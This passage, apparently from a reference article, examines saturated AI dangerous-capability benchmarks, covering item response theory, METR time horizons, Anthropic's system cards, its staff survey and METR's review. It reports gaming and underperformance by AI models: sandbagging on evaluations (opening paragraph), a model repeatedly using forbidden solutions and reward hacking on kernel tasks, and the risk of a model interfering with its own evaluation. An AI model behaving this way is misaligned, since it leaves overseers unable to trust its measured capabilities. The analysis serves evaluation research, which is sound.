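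Finally, a model might recognise a dangerous-capability evaluation and answer worse than it can. This more plausibly explains a plateau in one company's series of models than a plateau across several companies, because all of their models would have to underperform to about the same level. Testers can check whether a model fails a question but correctly answers harder questions on the same point. They can also train the model briefly on a few correct answers. If its score then rises far more than those answers could explain, it probably already had the knowledge.

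The models' answers help distinguish these causes. If a key is wrong, strong models from different developers will tend to agree with one another and disagree with the key. If a question is ambiguous, their answers will split between the reasonable readings. If the models share a weakness, a specialist will be able to show that their answers are wrong. That last step is an audit, and a plateau can't replace it, though auditors can use the plateau to decide where to start.

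### How tightly the leading models bunch

Akhtar and colleagues put a number on plateaus in 60 widely used text-based tests. Their saturation index compares the gap between the best and the fifth-best model with the gap that chance could produce. If s₁ and s₅ are the two scores and n is the number of questions, the index is:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √{[s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)] / √n}

Index = exp(−R²)

When the two scores are equal, R is 0 and the index is 1. When the gap between them is twice its standard error, the index is about 0.02. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7 and very high when it is at least 0.9. Saturation was high or very high for 29 of the 60 tests, including 14 for which it was very high.

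The index measures saturation for comparison, not how close scores are to the ceiling. The paper's formal definition requires scores near the test's maximum, but the index uses the best score so far as that maximum, so scores always meet the requirement. In the hypothetical 200-question test from the start of this reference, models that scored 11%, 12% and 13% would get an index of 0.97 if the formula used the best and third-best scores. Models that scored 88%, 89% and 90% would get the same index, although only this second group has reached the ceiling.

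The index also overstates saturation, because it divides by √n where the usual formula for the standard error divides by n. VCT's 322 questions therefore count as 18. If the five leading models ranged from o3's 43.8% to GPT-5.5's 52.0%, the index would be 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With all 322 questions counted, it would be 0.01, and the gap is large enough to detect. Akhtar and colleagues chose the square root because their tests range from a few dozen questions to several hundred thousand, and the largest would otherwise dominate the results. When they tried the usual formula, the tests stayed in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92, but only 18% stayed in the same category, so the ranking of tests is much more trustworthy than the count of 29.

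Older tests were more saturated, though the trend was weak. Of the tests less than two years old, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, and the difference was not statistically significant. Tests with more questions were less saturated, partly because the formula for the index includes the number of questions, n, and a larger n lowers the index for any given gap.

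Tests that experts had written or selected lasted longer than others of similar age. This is mildly encouraging for VCT, but the groups differed a lot in age, and when Akhtar and colleagues analysed all the factors together, only age and size had consistent effects. They found that the 40 tests with documented problems, such as wrong answers or leaked questions, were more saturated than the other 20. Faults could cause this by lowering the highest score a model can reach. But the faulty tests were also older, averaging 51 months compared with 31 for the rest, and people have had longer to find faults in older tests.

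The paper's most surprising conclusion is that hiding a test's questions doesn't protect it from saturation. This would matter a good deal for safety testing, where secrecy makes outside audits difficult, but the conclusion is based on only four private tests. If private tests became saturated half as often as public ones, one would expect about one of the four to be saturated instead of two, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Keeping questions private can also prevent leaks from raising scores, but the index can't show this benefit because a leak can raise scores without bringing the leading models closer together.

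### What each question contributes

A total score treats all questions alike. Item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams, instead estimates how hard each question is and how much it reveals about the test-taker. It starts with a grid that records which models got which questions right. Each model gets an ability, A, and each question gets a difficulty, D, on the same scale. The chance that the model answers correctly is:

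P = 1 / (1 + exp[−k(A − D)])

When a model's ability, A, equals a question's difficulty, D, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The third quantity, k, is the question's discrimination, which sets how steeply that chance rises with ability. A model two units above a question's difficulty gets it right 73% of the time if k is 0.5, 88% of the time if k is 1, and more than 99% of the time if k is 3. Nobody knows A, D or k in advance, so a computer searches for the values that make the observed grid of right and wrong answers most probable.

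The information a question gives about a model's ability is k²P(1 − P), which is greatest when P is one half. With k at 1, a question gives 0.25 units of information about a model whose ability matches the question's difficulty, and 0.018 units about a model four units of ability higher. Even a question with no flaws is therefore about 14 times less informative about the stronger model.

So far, P approaches 1 as ability grows, which is false for a faulty question. The repair is to add an upper limit, u:

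P = u / (1 + exp[−k(A − D)])

A sound question has a u of 1. For a faulty question, u is the chance that a correct test-taker matches the key, which the formula for the effective ceiling called m. As ability grows without limit, the expected score approaches the average of u over all the questions. With a share e of faulty questions, that average is (1 − e) + e·m, the effective ceiling again. (Multiple-choice tests also need a lower limit for guessing, which on VCT is close to zero.)

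One could then, in principle, estimate the ceiling from scores alone, but the upper limit is very hard to estimate in practice. A question that every model fails could have a u of zero or just be too difficult for all of them, and both explanations fit the data equally well. The method can do better when the key is wrong and weak models guess. On a four-option question, weak models match a wrong key about a quarter of the time, while strong models never match it because they choose the true answer. The curve then slopes downward, which shouldn't happen with a sound question, so an auditor should look at that question first.

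The method also needs results from many models. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) applies it to 192 models and 5,255 questions from eight safety tests, which measure how models behave, such as whether they comply with harmful requests, rather than what they can do. Three fixed sets of 25 questions were enough to recover the three underlying traits. For several of the tests, about ten questions chosen to suit each model gave a good estimate of the full score and cut the cost by 97% to 99%. Most of the questions were evidently redundant. A dangerous-capability evaluation that only one developer runs will seldom have results from close to 192 models.

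How useful a question still is depends on which models one wants to compare. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) introduces a set of reasoning tasks and finds that most of them separate middling models very well. Several also separate the best models, but none does much to distinguish weak ones. The theory behind this analysis assumes that a model's answers to different questions are independent given its ability, which, according to the paper, may not hold for some AI tests.

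Researchers at RAND, a policy research institute, have done the most with this method in biology. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) combined item response theory with a classification of tasks to find out what AI can newly do. They found that many benchmark tasks no longer provide information, but a "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that are, in theory, relevant to real-world risks.

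A total score can hide large gains on the tasks that separate models. Suppose every current model solves the same 700 of 1,000 tasks and none solves another 100, so the models differ only on the remaining 200. If a new model solves 60% of those 200 and its predecessor solved 30%, the success rate on them has doubled, but the total score has risen only from 76% to 82%. Someone who saw only the totals might conclude that the benchmark was nearly saturated and that little had changed. A developer could avoid this by reporting scores on the 200 tasks separately.

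Ellison and colleagues' finding is also relevant to the ceiling. Faulty tasks tend to be among the hard ones, but a model can't make large gains on a group of faulty tasks by getting better at biology. If success rates in a group are climbing, most of its tasks are probably sound. The evidence for a connection to real risk is weaker, because it comes from theory about which tasks matter, not from an experiment in which people used a model to do them.

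### Running out of long tasks

A test can also run out of hard tasks even if its existing tasks are sound. The clearest case is METR's set of tasks for AI agents, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and computer security. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, skilled people attempt most of the tasks first, and METR uses the time they need as the measure of difficulty. METR then fits a curve like the one above to each model's results to find the model's 50% time horizon, which is the task length at which it would succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model itself takes.

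METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes how METR enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or longer rose from 14 to 31. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) already calls the larger set "nearly saturated" and says that METR needs still longer tasks.

Claude Opus 4.6, which came out that month, solved more than 80% of the tasks. Its estimated time horizon was about 12 hours. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. Of the 19 software tasks that take people more than eight hours, the model solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably.

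The interval is so wide because finding the 50% point requires tasks on both sides of it. Many tasks were shorter, but few were long enough for the model to fail consistently, and the human time for many of the longest was only a guess. A handful of results therefore determined the upper end. The lower end is still useful, since the results show that the model could handle tasks of several hours. But the tasks were too saturated for a developer to show that the horizon was below, say, 40 hours. Anthropic relied partly on a survey of its own staff to judge how far this model could automate research. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

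Faulty tasks matter less here because METR looks for the 50% point. If 5% of the tasks are broken, a model can still pass 50% easily, but it can't reach 99% however good it is, which is one reason METR gives for not reporting a 99% horizon. METR also checks for two of the causes of false plateaus. It tests the software around the model on a separate, smaller set of tasks, and after the runs it checks whether the model had a large enough budget.

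Human time is an imperfect measure of how hard a task is for a machine. Among tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always solved about a third, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, used item response theory to re-estimate the horizons of 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks, without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed across tasks that took people 2 to 30 minutes, and elsewhere it rose roughly as METR assumes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to raise its horizon from 3 minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

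The estimates of how long people take on the tasks are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) carried that uncertainty through the whole calculation. The doubling time for horizons changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but the horizons themselves changed more. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the spread between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR's tasks are therefore better for measuring how fast models improve than for determining whether a particular model is below a fixed limit, as a safety threshold requires.

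In November 2026, METR published a revised set of measurements. The full title of Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) gives METR's current position, adding that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays an article in MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Some abilities continue to grow exponentially, but models are weaker where the work calls for judgement. In one new task, models designed AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. In another, models did worse than people at rating philosophical arguments.

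These tasks leave room for scores to rise again, but they have drawbacks. Two human attempts at each of 50 tasks of 32 hours would take 3,200 hours of specialist work, so METR has estimated how long people would need for the longest tasks instead of timing them. People have to mark open-ended tasks, which is slower than running a program and lets the markers' tastes affect the result. A task that every model fails also can't be used to rank the models. For now, the evaluation-design task, like the hypothetical test on which models scored 11% to 13%, supports a claim that models lack an ability. It will stop supporting that claim when a model produces a design that METR's staff would use.

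### Reading how a model solved a question

New tasks are expensive, so some researchers have tried to get more information from existing ones. A score leaves out nearly everything a model did. Two models that both answer correctly may differ in how directly they reached the answer or how many failed approaches they tried. A transcript is the full record of a model's work on a question. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), by researchers at LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and other groups, examines whether transcripts of correct answers reveal ability that the scores no longer show.

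The researchers simulated saturation with past results. They grouped models by the half-year of their release and treated a question as saturated if the three best models of the previous half-year had all solved it. They then tried to predict each newer model's ability on the remaining, harder questions, using only the transcripts of saturated questions it had answered correctly. They measured this ability with item response theory. The baseline prediction was that each new model's ability would equal the average for models of the previous half-year.

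The most successful method was pairwise judging, in which a language model picks which of two transcripts shows more ability. Comparing a new model's transcripts with those of older models of known ability then places it on the scale. The other methods scored each transcript alone, converted its text into numbers that represent its meaning, or measured simple features such as its length. The table gives the mean squared error of each method for 16 models released between mid-2025 and mid-2026.

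| Method | Science | Mathematics | Coding | Cybersecurity | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.65 | 1.32 | 2.14 | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Simple features | 0.43 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 1.57 | 0.86 |
| Numerical representation of the text | 0.40 | 0.66 | 1.69 | 1.29 | 1.01 |
| Scoring each transcript alone | 0.31 | 0.85 | 1.41 | 1.48 | 1.01 |
| Pairwise judging | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

Pairwise judging reduced the squared error more than fivefold overall. Its typical error was about 0.5 units of ability, compared with 1.2 for the baseline. On a question with a discrimination of 1, an error of 0.5 units could turn a 50% chance of success into a predicted 62%, which is accurate enough to be useful. Unlike every other method, pairwise judging did not become less accurate when the new model was far better than any of the older ones.

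The baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes no progress from one half-year to the next. A forecast that extended the past trend would be harder to beat. The improvement from pairwise judging was statistically significant only in coding and cybersecurity, where models work through many steps with tools. None of the tests covered virology, and the improvement in science, the closest subject tested, was not significant.

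Hidden reasoning is a further problem for science questions. Many companies don't show outsiders the reasoning their models write before answering, and that reasoning makes up more than 90% of the science transcripts. Without it, the method's error in science rose from 0.27 to 0.94, which is worse than the baseline's error in the main results. SecureBio or another outside tester would therefore probably need the developer to share the reasoning before trying the method on a test like VCT. In coding, the method still beat the baseline on all six closed models tested with their reasoning hidden, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

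The measure of true ability also has a weakness, because it comes from the questions that earlier models failed, and these are the most likely to be faulty. For science and mathematics, the researchers reduced the problem by drawing some of the hardest questions from a checked version of Humanity's Last Exam. For coding, they used tasks from SWE-bench, where many of the hidden tests reject correct solutions, so part of the coding ability that the judges predicted so well may be skill at passing bad tests.

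Pairwise judging did worst when the researchers tested it retrospectively on data from early 2025, including the first models trained to reason at length before answering. In mathematics, it underestimated these models by 2.1 to 3.0 units. On a question with a discrimination of 1, a model predicted to succeed half the time would have succeeded 89% to 95% of the time. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts only about halved the squared error, so unfamiliar text did not explain all of it. In mathematics and science together, the method failed to beat the baseline in four of the ten half-years tested. A developer that relied on it to show that a model lacked a dangerous ability would have been most misled about a new kind of model, whose abilities are the hardest to estimate by other means.

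## What developers have declared saturated, and what they did next

When a test can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the developer has to base that claim on something else. In February 2026, Anthropic was in this position with most of its automated tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the company's testing of the model, describes all the cyber tests and most of the tests for advanced biology and AI research as saturated.

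Anthropic sorts its tests by what a result can establish. Most are "rule-out" evaluations, on which a low score shows that a model falls short of some level of ability. Others are "rule-in" evaluations, which usually set a higher bar and provide evidence that a model has reached that level. Once a model passes a rule-out threshold, the test is saturated for that purpose, or "no longer useful to rule out the presence of that capability", but the pass doesn't show that the model is dangerous.

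One pair of long virology tasks has thresholds of both kinds. A score below 50% counts as evidence that a model can't significantly help people with basic technical training, a score above 80% counts as evidence that it can, and a score in between means more testing is needed. Opus 4.6's best scores in five attempts were 79% on one task and 90% on the other. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an older and generally weaker model, scored 89% on the first task, so this test no longer ranks Anthropic's models reliably either.

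### What Anthropic called saturated

The table lists the main tests behind Anthropic's statements about Opus 4.6. Some of the biology figures come from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which the company published the same month to assess the danger from all its models together.

| Test | Score of Opus 4.6 | Expert baseline or threshold | Sense in which the test is saturated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cybench | 93% per attempt, 100% within 30 attempts | None given | Nearly at the ceiling |
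| CyberGym | 66% | None given | Unclear |
| VCT | 48.3% | 22.1% (experts' average) | For ruling out |
| Creative biology questions | 60.3% | 14% (biologists with doctorates, on a subset) | For ruling out, though Anthropic set no threshold |
| BioMysteryBench | 61.5% | 57.3% (human baseline) | For ruling out |
| Short computational biology tasks | Passed the lower threshold on 6 of 6 and the upper on 3 of 6 | Set by outside partners | For ruling out |
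| AI research suite 1 | Passed the threshold on most tasks | Mostly experts' solutions | For ruling out, on most tasks |
| AI research suite 2 | 0.612 | 0.6 (designer's judgement) | For ruling out |

Anthropic gives no error rate or effective ceiling for any of these tests. OpenAI did better when it stopped using SWE-bench Verified, the programming test, by publishing an audit of the faulty tasks with its decision.

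Cybench is the clearest case of a test near its ceiling. It has 40 "capture the flag" challenges, security exercises in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic ran 37 of them. Opus 4.6 solved every one at least once in 30 attempts, so a perfect score is possible. On a single attempt it succeeded 93% of the time, up from 79% for Opus 4.5 and 60% for Sonnet 4.5. A later model could gain at most seven points, or fewer than three challenges, which would reveal little about how much better it was.

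The score on CyberGym, which uses flaws in real software, doesn't support the same conclusion, since a third of the attempts failed. Broken tasks might explain the failures, but Anthropic doesn't say so. Its policy also had no formal cyber threshold. In Anthropic's breakdown of capture-the-flag results, the model solved 45 of 49 challenges across five categories. Readers can't tell whether the other four are hard or broken.

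Anthropic had another reason to look beyond these tests. Its staff had seen the model do things the tests didn't cover, including some they had expected only from later models. This is a good argument for new tests because it shows that the old ones were too narrow, but a model may still score well below the maximum on a narrow test. Anthropic said it would invest in harder tests and closer monitoring for misuse, and that it might start blocking traffic it judged malicious.

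Developers called biology tests saturated mostly because models had outscored human experts or passed thresholds set in advance. Anthropic had set its VCT threshold at the virologists' average, and Opus 4.6 scored more than twice that. The February Risk Report still includes the VCT score, but only "to measure trend". This is sensible, because the test can still compare models even though it can't rule out dangerous capability. SecureBio's creative biology questions, which are about harmless organisms, also still distinguished between models. Sonnet 4.5 scored 48.8%, Opus 4.5 52.4% and Opus 4.6 60.3%.

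Anthropic doesn't rely heavily on the creative biology scores. It would expect a model that scored poorly on them to be unable to help design a new weapon, but it doesn't know what score should cause alarm. It also worries that by comparing each model only with the one before, it could miss when a model crosses an important threshold, since every step would look small.

On BioMysteryBench, Opus 4.6 scored about four points above the human baseline. With 99 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is nearly five points, so the model may not be better than the experts. The test is still saturated for the purpose of ruling out expert ability, because that would require the model to score clearly below the experts.

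### The AI research tests

For AI research, the level at issue was one that Anthropic calls AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it could take over the whole job of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. Anthropic tested for it with two suites of tasks.

In the first suite, the model improves machine-learning code or trains small models. One task is to speed up a kernel, a small program that does heavy computation on a chip. Anthropic set the threshold at a 100-fold speedup and estimated that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached 190-fold with the usual software around it and 427-fold with an experimental version of that software. On another task, it made the training of a small language model 34 times faster, compared with 4 times faster for an expert's solution.

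These scores measure speed, so they have no natural maximum like the 100% on a question set. The model scored too high for Anthropic to use the results as reassurance, but it had not reached a ceiling. Better software more than doubled one score, which suggests that ordinary testing had missed some of the model's ability. Anthropic also found that the model had repeatedly used forbidden solutions in two parts of a kernel test, which can inflate scores and makes them harder to interpret.

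Opus 4.6 had not passed everything in this suite. One task requires a model to write a compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a computer) for an unfamiliar programming language. Opus 4.6's compiler handled 66% of the complex test cases, below the 90% threshold. The model also fell short of the expert's result on the harder version of a forecasting problem. Anthropic still announced it was discontinuing the whole suite, because most of it no longer provided evidence for ruling out the ability.

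The second suite consists of scaled-down versions of research projects that Anthropic staff had worked on. Opus 4.6 scored 0.612, just above the rule-out threshold of 0.6, and Opus 4.5 had already scored 0.604. According to the Risk Report, the suite's designer had chosen the threshold by judgement. A model scoring this close to such a rough threshold could easily fall on either side of it. Anthropic had said in advance that scores above the threshold would need closer scrutiny.

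### The survey of 16 staff

Anthropic relied mainly on its own employees for that scrutiny. It asked 16 members of its technical staff whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher in their field within three months, given improvements to the tools and software around it. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it.

Anthropic then contacted all five who had not answered "unlikely". Some of their answers looked inconsistent; for example, some doubted that the model could handle a week-long task even with human help, or said it saved them very little time. Anthropic reported that each of the five either had been thinking of a different or easier threshold or had become more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the final result as 0 of 16.

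The staff also said that the model couldn't manage a week of ambiguous work alone, didn't understand the organisation's priorities well enough to make trade-offs, and had trouble revising a plan when it learned something new. These answers are useful because the automated tests hardly measured those abilities. The same people estimated that the model raised their productivity by between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100%.

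Sixteen answers are weak evidence of what a whole company's staff think. If Anthropic had drawn the 16 respondents at random, the first set of answers would be compatible with anywhere from 14% to 56% of its technical staff thinking that the model could replace an entry-level researcher. Even a result of 0 in 16 would be compatible with up to about 17% thinking so. The staff could also be wrong about the model, even if they all agreed.

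Anthropic wrote that the case for Opus 4.6 being below the AI R&D-4 threshold was "more tenuous than for any previous model" and that it expected models to cross the threshold in the near future. It therefore prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, which its policy required only for models that had reached AI R&D-4. Preparing the report anyway reduced the harm that a mistaken survey could do.

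### METR's review

METR, which runs the time-horizon tests, examined this part of Anthropic's Risk Report with access to the survey questions and other unpublished material. In its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence did not adequately support this.

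Many of METR's objections concern the survey:

- The lowest probability that staff could choose for the main question was "unlikely", defined as under 50%. Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 49% would have given the same answer.
- The survey's title and opening lines told staff that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the next safety level. A table asked about capabilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Both could have nudged people towards low answers.
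- Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied higher risk. METR had no reason to think that it pressed them hard in this case, but people may find it more difficult to give an unwelcome answer in a conversation than on a form.
- In METR's own experiments with software developers, people had judged AI's effect on their work poorly. METR was especially doubtful that staff could predict how much better a model would become with improved tools if they had spent little time with it.

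The follow-up moved answers in only one direction, which may be the most serious of these problems. The 11 people who answered "unlikely" could also have misread the question, and some might have changed their answers if Anthropic had asked them the same follow-up questions.

METR also found a mistake in the count. Anthropic wrote in its Risk Report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, but one of the five people it contacted never directly answered the main question. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different." An accurate summary would have been that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one didn't say. METR rated this a significant issue in its original review. It then wrote a second version without two of its criticisms, because it expected Anthropic to correct the count and to add that the survey had asked only about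 "modest" improvements to the software around the model.

A different objection would apply even to a perfect survey. Anthropic argued that risks were low because the model couldn't fully automate research, but METR pointed out that progress could speed up dramatically well before full automation. If AI systems wrote all the code, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people chose the direction, research could move much faster without being fully automated. Neither Anthropic's threshold nor any test built around it would detect this kind of acceleration.

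METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because it had tested the model itself and because the public had used the model for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. METR said that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's original evidence. But developers don't yet have evidence from public use when they decide whether to release a model. METR's own tests also had few tasks long enough to put a firm upper limit on this model's ability.

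For future surveys, METR recommended recruiting more participants, wording questions neutrally, recording how much each person had used the model, and offering either an option for chances below 1% or a space to write any percentage. It also suggested tracking how efficiently new algorithms use computing power and how much the company spends on different parts of its research, since either might reveal an acceleration earlier. Anthropic had the right to veto the review's publication, but METR published it without redactions.

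### What replaced the tests in later models

Claude Mythos Preview followed Opus 4.6 and was a stronger model. According to *Section 2*, an online summary of part of Anthropic's system card for the model, it beat the best human performance on all the automated AI research tasks, and the suite was "now saturated". Anthropic still judged that the model couldn't substitute for its researchers, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

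The results also show that at least one of the discarded tests was still useful for comparing models, even if Anthropic could no longer draw conclusions about safety from it. On the kernel task, Mythos Preview's best speedup was 399 times, more than double the 190 times that Opus 4.6 reached in the standard set-up. The difference would be more persuasive if the measure were steadier, because Opus 4.5 had reached 252 times, more than its successor. Anthropic also attached a note to Mythos Preview's task results about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

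Anthropic's later judgements rest more on comparisons with its staff and on the speed of progress. Anthropic wrote that Claude Mythos 5 remained well below its human engineers. It said the same of Mythos 5.1 and added that the model's effect on the pace of Anthropic's research was in line with existing trends. Anthropic reported that METR's outside testing of Mythos 5.1 was consistent with this assessment. The system card for Claude Opus 5 has separate sections on the trajectory of Anthropic's models' capabilities and on internal measures.

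Anthropic also changed its thresholds. Its August *Risk Report* (2026) describes new ones for automated AI research and novel weapons. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's clearest tests were by then saturated, and that the threshold for novel weapons had changed from whether a model could "significantly help" a capable team to whether it could "functionally substitute" for expertise.

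The second wording appears to set a higher bar, since a model can help a team a great deal without being able to replace its best scientist. It is also more definite, and Anthropic could reasonably say that nobody knew how to test for "significant" help. But a developer that redefines the danger level just after its tests stop ruling out the old one will invite suspicion, even if its reasons are good. Publishing the result under both definitions would let readers see whether the change affected it.

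Anthropic had made a smaller change of this kind for Opus 4.6. In one trial, experts used the model to write a difficult laboratory protocol, and graders counted the critical errors out of a possible 18. Anthropic had previously said that an average below 4.5 would be an important warning sign, but it lowered that threshold to 1.8 after consulting experts. Participants using Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6 errors, so the change didn't affect the outcome, but an average of 3 with a later model would have been a warning sign only under the old threshold.

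### The biology judgement on Mythos 5.1

By the time of Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic relied mostly on experts to judge whether a model had reached the higher biological and chemical level, CB-2. The experts tried to get the model to show the strategic judgement, original ideas and reliable technical advice that a rare specialist could offer, and concluded that it fell short.

Outside reviewers who examined the public evidence agreed that the model probably hadn't reached CB-2. They worried mainly that the conclusion depended on so few people. Some of the evaluations may have involved fewer than ten experts, and only three gave feedback on chemical weapons. With three experts, one person's unusual standards or lack of skill at prompting could decide the result. The reviewers also worried that this kind of testing takes too long. If models improve quickly and companies have less time before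 each release, expert studies may describe models already out of date.

Higher scores were still possible on one automated test, in which the model must find patterns in sequences of RNA, a molecule that carries genetic instructions in cells, and then design new sequences. Anthropic lists it as one of two automated CB-2 tests in the system card for Claude Opus 5. Human participants could spend two to three hours on the task. Mythos 5.1 had two hours of tool use, a graphics chip and up to one million tokens, the units of text that a model reads and writes.

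The reviewers estimated that the people had 2 to 10 times the model's resources. A million tokens cost about $50 at the public version's price, and the reviewers put the pay of a scientist with the relevant skills at $150 to $250 an hour. Two to three hours would therefore cost $300 to $750, or 6 to 15 times as much as the tokens. The estimate is rough, partly because the model also used a chip, which costs money to run.

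Giving the model the same budget as human scientists isn't really the right standard, however, because an attacker who could get a dangerous design for $5,000 of computing wouldn't stop at $50. The reviewers asked Anthropic to raise the budget, publish how the score changes with it, or justify the limit. Until Anthropic does so, part of the gap between the model's score and a perfect one may be due to the budget.

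The reviewers also objected that Anthropic hadn't disclosed any outside assessment of the model's biological and chemical abilities, although it had given outsiders a similar version to assess other risks, such as those from autonomous AI. At a minimum, they wanted a third party to see all the unpublished data behind the judgement, question the company about it and publish a conclusion. SecureBio's report on a recent Anthropic Risk Report describes this kind of access. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, notes that the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in Anthropic's governance, could have requested an external review for the August Risk Report but had not.

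### The cost of giving up a test too early

When a model scores high, a developer can mistakenly discard a test that still works, or make the opposite mistake of treating points lost to faulty questions as proof that the model has more to learn.

Anthropic came close to the first mistake with its AI research suite. Opus 4.6 had not yet reached the thresholds on the compiler task and the harder forecasting task, so those tasks could still have supported a narrow claim about what it couldn't do. They probably gave little reassurance about its ability to do a whole job, and Mythos Preview soon passed both thresholds. But Anthropic couldn't have known in February how quickly that would happen, and running an existing automatic test on one more model takes little effort compared with an expert trial.

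The loss is greater for public question sets. Ho and Berg point out that these are the only evaluations whose results outsiders can easily compare numerically over time and between companies. Readers can also usually look at sample questions to see what a score means, whereas descriptions of other evaluations often omit too much for readers to interpret the results. A company that replaces a question set with a staff survey therefore gives outsiders a measure they mostly have to trust instead of one they can interpret. The change would matter most at a company like Google DeepMind, which relied on question sets for most of its biological testing.

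The system card for Opus 4.6 leaves out the biology tests that Opus 4.5 had saturated, because they could no longer rule a danger in or out. This shortens a 200-page document, but it also means readers can't see whether scores are still rising. McCaslin and colleagues argue that the public should be able to see what developers test, how they test and how the results inform their decisions. By that principle, a developer that drops a test should at least report the last score, explain why it dropped the test and say what will replace it.

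Running fewer old tests before a release would give developers more time to notice problems such as a model interfering with its own evaluation. Anthropic says that its staff, under time pressure, used Opus 4.6 heavily to debug its evaluation software and analyse the results. It didn't think this posed a significant risk with Opus 4.6, but a model with bad aims could use such access to influence how its abilities are measured. The best tests to drop are those like Cybench, on which even a perfect score would be barely higher than Opus 4.6's.

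### The cost of mistaking faulty questions for headroom

The opposite mistake leads to false reassurance. Anthropic's results for Opus 4.6 may include an example, in a test for a lower level of autonomy than AI R&D-4. The test uses 45 of the harder tasks from SWE-bench Verified, each of which should take a software engineer more than an hour. A model passes if it solves more than half of them on average. Opus 4.6 averaged 21.24, just below the threshold of 22.5.

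If only three of the 45 tasks were broken and the model earned nothing on them, it solved 21.24 of the 42 sound tasks, or 50.6%, which is above the threshold. OpenAI's audit had found serious faults in at least 16.4% of the full SWE-bench Verified set. At that rate, about seven of the 45 tasks would be broken, and the model would have solved 56% of the rest.

Anthropic calls the 45 tasks "valid", so it may already have removed some bad ones, but it gives no error rate. The model may also have remembered some published solutions, which would inflate its score. Anthropic had already put the protections for this level in place, so the result did not change them. Still, three bad tasks would have been enough to reverse the result of a test with a fixed threshold.

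The same mistake could distort a larger gap on VCT. If a fifth of the questions were faulty and earned no points, 20 of the roughly 33 points that Grok 4.6 missed would be unattainable. It therefore matters a good deal whether xAI accounted for this lower maximum score when it set its threshold for concern.

For a release decision, mistaking a test's faults for headroom is usually worse than discarding the test too early. Discarding it too early leaves a developer with less evidence, and a careful developer will respond by adding safeguards, as Anthropic did with its sabotage report. Mistaking faults for headroom gives a developer evidence that looks sound and supports weaker safeguards. But discarding a test too early can also lead to weaker safeguards if the softer evidence that replaces it is too reassuring. For example, a survey with "under 50%" as its lowest option could have produced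 a reassuring result for a model with a 40% chance of crossing the threshold.

Developers can reduce both risks by setting a rule-out threshold as a share of the sound questions and adjusting the score after an audit of the test. They can then keep running the test to follow the trend after a model passes the threshold.

### Adding safeguards without knowing the ceiling

Developers have an argument for not waiting for such an audit. Anthropic describes the stronger protections it gave Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, taken when rising scores meant it could no longer rule out the danger. It didn't need to know how close the scores were to the top of each test. Unnecessary protections would mostly cause inconvenience and expense, but wrongly withholding them could do enormous harm.

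This argument works well for the decision Anthropic faced. An audit of VCT could change how many points a model still had to gain, but would be very unlikely to put a model that had clearly outscored the experts back below them.

But scoring above experts on one test has not been enough to trigger stronger protections. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4 under its lighter ASL-2 protections even though the Risk Report says that all its models in the comparison exceeded the human baseline on VCT. Anthropic relied on other evidence that Sonnet 4 was less capable, including a smaller benefit to participants in a controlled trial. In practice, then, Anthropic treats a score above experts as removing one source of reassurance, and adds protections when too few others remain.

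Safeguards also block more useful work as dangerous abilities become harder to separate from beneficial ones. For novel weapons, Anthropic says that blocking every relevant use could seriously hold back beneficial research in the life sciences, and that it isn't clear whether any way of making the risk very low would be worth that loss. A precaution that is easy to justify for requests about known weapons is therefore much harder to justify for advanced biology in general, where a better measurement of what the model can do would be very valuable.

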